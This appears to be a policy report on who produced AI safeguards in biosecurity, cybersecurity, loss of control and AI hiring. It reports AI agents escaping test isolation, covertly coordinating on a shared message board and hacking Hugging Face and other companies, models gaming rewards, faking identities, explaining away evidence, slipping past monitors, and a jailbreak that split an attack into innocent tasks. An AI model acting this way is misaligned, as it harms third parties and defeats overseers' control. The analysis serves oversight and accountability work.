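Most screening software checks for similarity to known threats, but AI can redesign a protein to reduce that similarity. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the results through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software failed to flag thousands of the redesigned versions.

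Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the researchers worked on a repair with four commercial DNA suppliers. Epstein and colleagues report that the repaired software flagged 97% of the malicious orders in a second test. The experiment took place on computers, so it could not show whether any of the redesigned proteins would have worked. A later laboratory study tested this with harmless proteins, and its results suggested that current AI tools may not be good enough to hide a protein from the repaired software and keep it working.

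A July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), made the test harder by using only short pieces of 5,505 sequences, most of them redesigned. Two of the four software tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. These results are reassuring about the design tools now in wide use, but less so about future ones. The team expects this kind of screening to become less effective as AI improves, and software that predicts what a sequence does is not ready for use. Some of the team worked for companies that make or use the screening tools, so an independent test would be useful.

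Suppliers can also use good software badly. In 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues found that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The IGSC called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. The objection has some merit, since a supplier has good reason to trust a famous laboratory, but an attacker could also try to place orders in a respected laboratory's name.

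Companies and nonprofits did most of this testing and repair without a government order. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science took part in both AI studies and gives away screening software. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, also gives away screening software. NIST contributed test data and technical standards, and the November policy will require it to test the screening systems itself.

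### Does DNA screening count against the claim?

The common claim holds up well for biological weapons if DNA screening does not count as an AI safeguard. Developers chose the thresholds and built the filters, and a few statutes on frontier AI followed. A good argument for excluding screening is that it does not limit how anyone builds, releases or uses an AI model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on AI developers.

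The White House first made this measure compulsory through an executive order on AI, so it would be odd to ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to count the federal funding rules and treat the industry's 2009 protocol and older laws, such as the 2004 ban on making smallpox without authorization, as background. The claim then leaves out an important producer, the White House, which used its control over research money to create a compulsory safeguard against a catastrophic risk without a frontier statute or an AI company's framework. The False Claims Act, a long-standing law against defrauding the government, backed that control.

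This exception also does not fit the pattern claimed for present harms, because it did not come from a lawsuit or from a regulator pursuing a company. As of December 2026, many of the new duties have yet to take effect, and a later president could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

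## Who produced safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Criminals and spies already use AI to attack computer systems, and governments had agencies to defend against such attacks long before the first chatbot. Cyberattacks are therefore a harder test of the common claim than biological weapons, because if established agencies were going to use their existing powers to restrict AI, they would probably have started with cyberattacks.

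### Catching attackers among the users

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have threat-intelligence teams that look for people using their products to commit crimes or to spy. An investigation often starts when software flags a suspicious pattern of requests or a security firm sends a tip. Investigators look for other accounts that the same people control and work out what they are trying to do. The company then bans the accounts and warns any victims it can identify. It may also give other companies and the authorities "indicators" to search for in their own networks, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, and may later publish a report.

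Anthropic described one such investigation in November 2025. That September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, by a group it believed the Chinese government was sponsoring. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. It split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test defenses. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over ten days the company banned the accounts it found, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that the public report left out the indicators they needed to verify its claims.

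OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hacking, scam and propaganda operations. It found that they were mostly using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Some models released since then can find and exploit software flaws largely on their own, so that finding is now dated.

In November 2025 Google described malicious programs that query a language model while they run. One of them, which Google linked to Russian military hackers and attacks on Ukraine, got its commands from Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google can ban people who misuse its own Gemini models, but it could not ban anyone from using Qwen.

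The Qwen case suggests that bans are limited in general because an attacker can move to another model. Some models are also easier to misuse than others. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Threat reports also cannot show how many attackers a company missed. If a company bans twice as many accounts as the year before, attacks may have doubled or its detection may have improved. Companies choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant. Still, the bans are safeguards in force, and the companies produced them by enforcing their own terms of service.

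### Restricting who gets the most capable models

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model, from the start, because a ban comes only after someone has started to misuse a model. The model, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, could find highly complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. By June, Anthropic was saying that it had found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

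Anthropic initially withheld the model from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and organizations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

How much time this approach gains depends on how fast other developers catch up and how fast people install fixes. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the signatories were also selling the technology that made such attacks easier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets.

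OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for Astra, the model it had judged Critical in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These restrictions fit the common claim well, because each company decided for itself that its model was too dangerous for general use and chose who could have access to it.

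### The June 2026 order and the August framework

The US government wanted to see such models earlier. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. The order followed months of reported debate between officials worried about AI-enabled attacks and officials who did not want to slow the industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

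The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists the agencies as the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

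The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as the members of a program like Glasswing. Politico reported that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

The order gave the government no power to block a release. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order prohibits any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer could decline to take part, or release a model after a worrying test, without violating the order.

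The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, according to Alston & Bird. It directed the US Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into or damage computers (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Of the order's provisions, this one relied most clearly on established legal powers, but it applied to people who misuse AI and put no duty on the companies that make it.

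The agencies met their deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the government was inviting the companies to take part, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

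Because of this secrecy, the public cannot tell which models have crossed the threshold, which developers have given access, or whether any test has changed a release. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

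If VandeHei's report is right, the government has been blocking models without a public rule that lets it do so. But VandeHei did not name the models or say what would have happened to a company that refused. The report is a reason to doubt that developers always make the final decision about their models, though it has too little detail to support a count of government safeguards.

### What the agencies advised

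Security agencies have also published a good deal of advice. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA led the writing of guidelines for building AI systems securely, which the NSA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries endorsed. The guidelines were voluntary and mainly about protecting AI systems from attack.

On June 22, 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told company boards to make sure that their defenses would work during a real incident and to use AI to strengthen them, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The partnership estimated that the time left was a matter of months, and the companies gave the same estimate two months later.

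Advice like this may prevent more damage than many formal rules, since an attack fails if its target has already fixed the flaw. But it does not count as a safeguard by the definition used here, because it is not binding.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it, and it protects bank logins, private messages and most of the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

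Later discoveries did affect "some cryptography currently in use", according to a December 2 announcement by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies said American AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British cyber officials also confirmed the discovery and said there was no immediate threat.

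The NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should resist a future quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. The agency suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that could not yet switch. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the faster move the same day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

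A compulsory measure already supported this advice. Another executive order from June 2026 requires post-quantum protection for the most important systems, by 2030 for keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. The order originally targeted quantum computers, however, so it is at most a partial example of an AI safeguard.

The agencies did not name the affected methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST, the civilian standards agency, had said very little and that the people who knew the details were apparently sworn to secrecy. The public had to rely on fragments of information, many from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

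The NSA had also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered work on cryptography, and all three did, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic still published research on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, so its pause either did not cover everything or did not stop it from publishing earlier work.

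On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic described their own response in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

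The statement did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests the companies had doubts about the NSA's request. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released the next day that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

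Both positions have merit. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and a pause leaves less to steal. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could eliminate most of the lead that defenders need.

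The NSA is considering further measures and has shared its proposals with the companies. They include requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work on cryptography, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If adopted, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

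### Who gets the credit when companies join by choice?

The August framework is hard to classify as the work of either developers or government. Companies decide whether to submit their models, so they are the producers under the rule used for the White House and Seoul commitments. But companies also wrote the detailed policies under those commitments. The government designed the August framework's tests and set its threshold, and participating companies cannot choose an easier one.

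It is fairest to share the credit between government and developers, and to count a test only after a developer has submitted a model. The scheme is then evidence that government did more than is commonly claimed, but not that it compelled anyone. If VandeHei's account of rejected models is accurate, the government alone should get credit for those rejections.

The NSA asked for the cryptography pause, and the companies carried it out. They count as its producers, with a note about the pressure on them, which may have been considerable because they also depend on the government for contracts and favorable rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on their own models are easier to credit to the companies, although both were consulting officials closely at the time.

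The US government's known measures to restrict the models themselves were voluntary, except for an export-control directive on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is surprising given the history of biological weapons safeguards. No agency had broad authority over AI in biology, yet the White House made DNA screening compulsory for federally funded scientists. The NSA and CISA had experts, legal duties and decades of experience in cybersecurity, but they mostly ran tests, gave advice and made requests.

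One reason may be that a duty to protect computer systems does not give officials power over the companies that build AI. The NSA has authority over the security of classified government systems, and prosecutors can charge a hacker, but neither power clearly lets officials stop a company from releasing a model. The compulsory rules in both fields instead applied to those the government already funded or directed, namely scientists with federal grants in one field and agencies with computer systems to protect in the other.

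## Has anyone besides developers produced safeguards against loss of control?

An AI system can act against its operators' intentions without any attacker, and can do so inside the developer's network before the public has used it. Outsiders are therefore less able to see or stop loss of control than the other catastrophic risks.

By mid-2026, developers were testing new models for misalignment, a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. They also monitored some of the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that their staff used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this monitoring and a review done before employees can use a new model. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April,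 the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

Anthropic chose these measures itself. It later admitted that they mostly did not cover its safety tests, especially those that other organizations ran for it. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that included 198 no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions by exploiting flaws in a shared software service. They used the service as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the problems they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved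 ones. Some agents went looking for answers on Hugging Face and broke into its servers on July 11. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face's security team was the first to detect the attack, and contained it. On July 16, the company announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the break-in.

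OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had started using the message board in May, during training. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who handled an outage in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

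After the incident, OpenAI (2026) shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like ExploitGym. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

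### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, began notifying the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

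The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in Python. Fifteen computers ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. Claude then used login details from one of those computers to get into a security company's systems.

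In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had treated their targets as part of a simulation. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then rerun the model from that point. Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

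The September report also made public a fourth break-in, which had happened about eight months earlier, in January. The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR to examine.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. In a reversal of normal regulation, it had also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. By default these tests must run without internet access, and testers must confirm that each problem has a solution, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task.

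Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

### A false murder tip and other actions on government websites

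On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip for the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

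Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false tip and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed the tip and several other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

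Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic itself decided what to change, and has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

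SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. Nothing known about the Hugging Face incident comes close to any of these three.

The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, fits better. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied. But California would have had to show that secretly passing messages amounted to deceiving OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state did not take that view. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

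The attorney general's power to enforce a developer's own framework could still matter. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The state will find a promise hard to enforce if the company can word it ambiguously and then interpret it.

Newsom responded to the gap in September with an executive order. It told state agencies to prepare recommendations by November 16 on compulsory outside checks, auditors based inside companies, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. These measures are only proposals, and neither of California's two recent audit laws requires developers to undergo an audit. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that one law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and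 the other requires auditors to register from 2029.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

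As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The delay gives staff some time to find problems in a model before they use it to help build its successor.

The six-week delay probably does little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors do not have to wait. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic fixes weaknesses it would otherwise have carried into the next training run.

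### What outside evaluators can and cannot do

METR has produced much of the outside evidence about loss of control. It ran a trial assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It had documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results by the time it called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

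METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, much of the reason to think the risk is low will disappear as models become more capable.

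The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The terms were better for a November review of another section, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In that review, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

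OpenAI also set limits on its outside investigators. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period included the attack but not the warnings that staff had missed in May and June.

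In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for internal use, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its technical report on the model and said later training had largely fixed the problem. Apollo may have influenced Anthropic, but the company itself decided to release the final version.

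The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it has no more power over American developers than these private groups do. In August it disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet in nine of 43 test runs. The model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, according to Liu and Gold in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. The institute no longer provides that access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That change is a safeguard against loss of control, but it limits only the institute's own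 tests.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is stronger, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas METR's first agreement to investigate the Claude break-ins lasts eight weeks and needs both sides' consent to continue. Lawsuits by states and a federal investigation may eventually force companies to change, but they had not done so by early December.

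### Can the public rely on developers to report their own failures?

Developers can do some things that outsiders cannot do without their help. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of training, tests and other model activity for similar cases, and found none as severe. Only OpenAI could shut down its research model or change how it trained the next one. Hugging Face and PyPI stopped the damage on their own systems but could not correct the models that caused it.

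However, the companies' first accounts of the 2026 incidents were too favorable. Anthropic missed a break-in and misjudged the cause of the others, while OpenAI took until August to disclose the warnings it had received before the attack. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. The companies published these corrections themselves, which is evidence against deliberate concealment. But even an honest company can report only what it has found, and Anthropic did not search for break-ins until OpenAI had disclosed one.

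Better monitoring may not solve this problem. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they classified everything as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. An independent investigator might catch such a mistake, but only with access to the records and enough time to study them. Developers currently decide how much access and time to give. A law could require them to monitor all high-risk tests and admit inspectors they cannot dismiss, but developers would still do the technical work.

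## Who produced safeguards against discriminatory AI in hiring?

In 2026, American law barely addressed runaway AI agents, but it had banned discrimination in hiring for more than 60 years. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws protect people with disabilities and people aged 40 or over. These laws apply whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. Because they predate AI hiring tools, this section treats them as background and counts as safeguards only the measures that applied them to AI or added something new.

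### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer can break these laws in two ways. The first is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. For example, iTutorGroup's software rejected tutors above a set age. One applicant exposed that rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the more recent one.

Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but hurts one protected group more than another without a good enough business reason, even if nobody intends the harm. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show with statistics that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the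 practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to use. Age cases are easier for employers, who need only show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

Most AI hiring lawsuits depend on disparate impact. A model trained on a company's past hires can learn to score applicants higher if they resemble those hires, or lower if they have employment gaps, which are more common among people who have been ill, even if no one designed it to do so.

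In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose a program advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67, so the program fails. To pass, it would have to advance at least 48 women.

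The rule can mislead in both directions. The same rates among ten men and ten women could easily be due to chance. Rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but among thousands of applicants a gap that size would almost never happen by chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age or disability.

### What early complaints and lawsuits changed

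In March 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits that civil rights groups, a union and job seekers had brought under old civil rights laws. It agreed to stop letting advertisers target job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Private plaintiffs had changed a system that millions of people used. However, the settlement restricted advertisers' choices and did not change the algorithm that decided which users saw an ad.

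It is harder to say who produced the safeguard at HireVue, which sold software that scored video interviews, partly by analyzing applicants' faces. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the practice was unfair and deceptive. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, though it kept scoring what applicants said. The company explained that the visual data added little to its predictions as its analysis of language improved.

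The FTC never announced action against HireVue, so the company produced this safeguard itself, though under pressure. That pressure came from the complaint, bad press coverage of the technology, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2020 and required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyze a video interview. HireVue's own explanation is also plausible, since a company has little reason to defend a controversial feature that barely works.

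### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. Workday is a much larger defendant than iTutorGroup. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs cite testimony about the scale of its recruiting software, through which people submitted more than 356 million applications in 2024.

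Workday's main defense is that it only sells software and its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as its customers' "agent", meaning someone to whom an employer has delegated part of its work. According to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), she reasoned that rejecting and recommending candidates is a traditional part of hiring, and the plaintiffs alleged that Workday's tools did both. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A spreadsheet would not be an agent, because employers don't delegate decisions to it.

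Lin also worried that, without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and employers used it without knowing. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it recruited candidates for employers.

Seyfarth, a law firm, cautioned that a quick rejection might mean only that the software had applied an employer's minimum requirements. Judge Lin had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

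The case has grown since then. In May 2025, the court allowed people aged 40 or over to opt in to a collective action. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had disagreed, according to HR Dive (2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software used employment gaps as a proxy for disability. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's list of developments in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

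On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of these people. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes the case much harder to prove from applicants' own accounts, but it does not show that the features had no effect on who was rejected, because most applications fail at any employer.

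The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need from employers. A magistrate judge ruled in May that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and so did not have to produce it. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers are also partly responsible. In January, Lin wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of the companies on it.

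Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. After almost four years, the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring has not forced Workday to change its software or pay an applicant. The 2024 ruling may have made other vendors more careful, but it does not bind other courts.

There are few similar cases. Experts cited in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal say that applicants often do not know an employer used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated. The main newer case is against Eightfold AI, which sells software that ranks candidates by their "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs accuse it of compiling reports on applicants from unverified outside sources without their knowledge or consent. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the case was ongoing. The case concerns secrecy and consent more than bias, so even a win for the plaintiffs might leave a discriminatory ranking in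 place as long as applicants knew about it.

### Laws written for AI hiring

New York City was first to require audits. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use a covered hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates ratios like the one above for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. An employer can legally keep using a tool that scores below 0.8.

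Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. The law largely leaves that judgment to the employer, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

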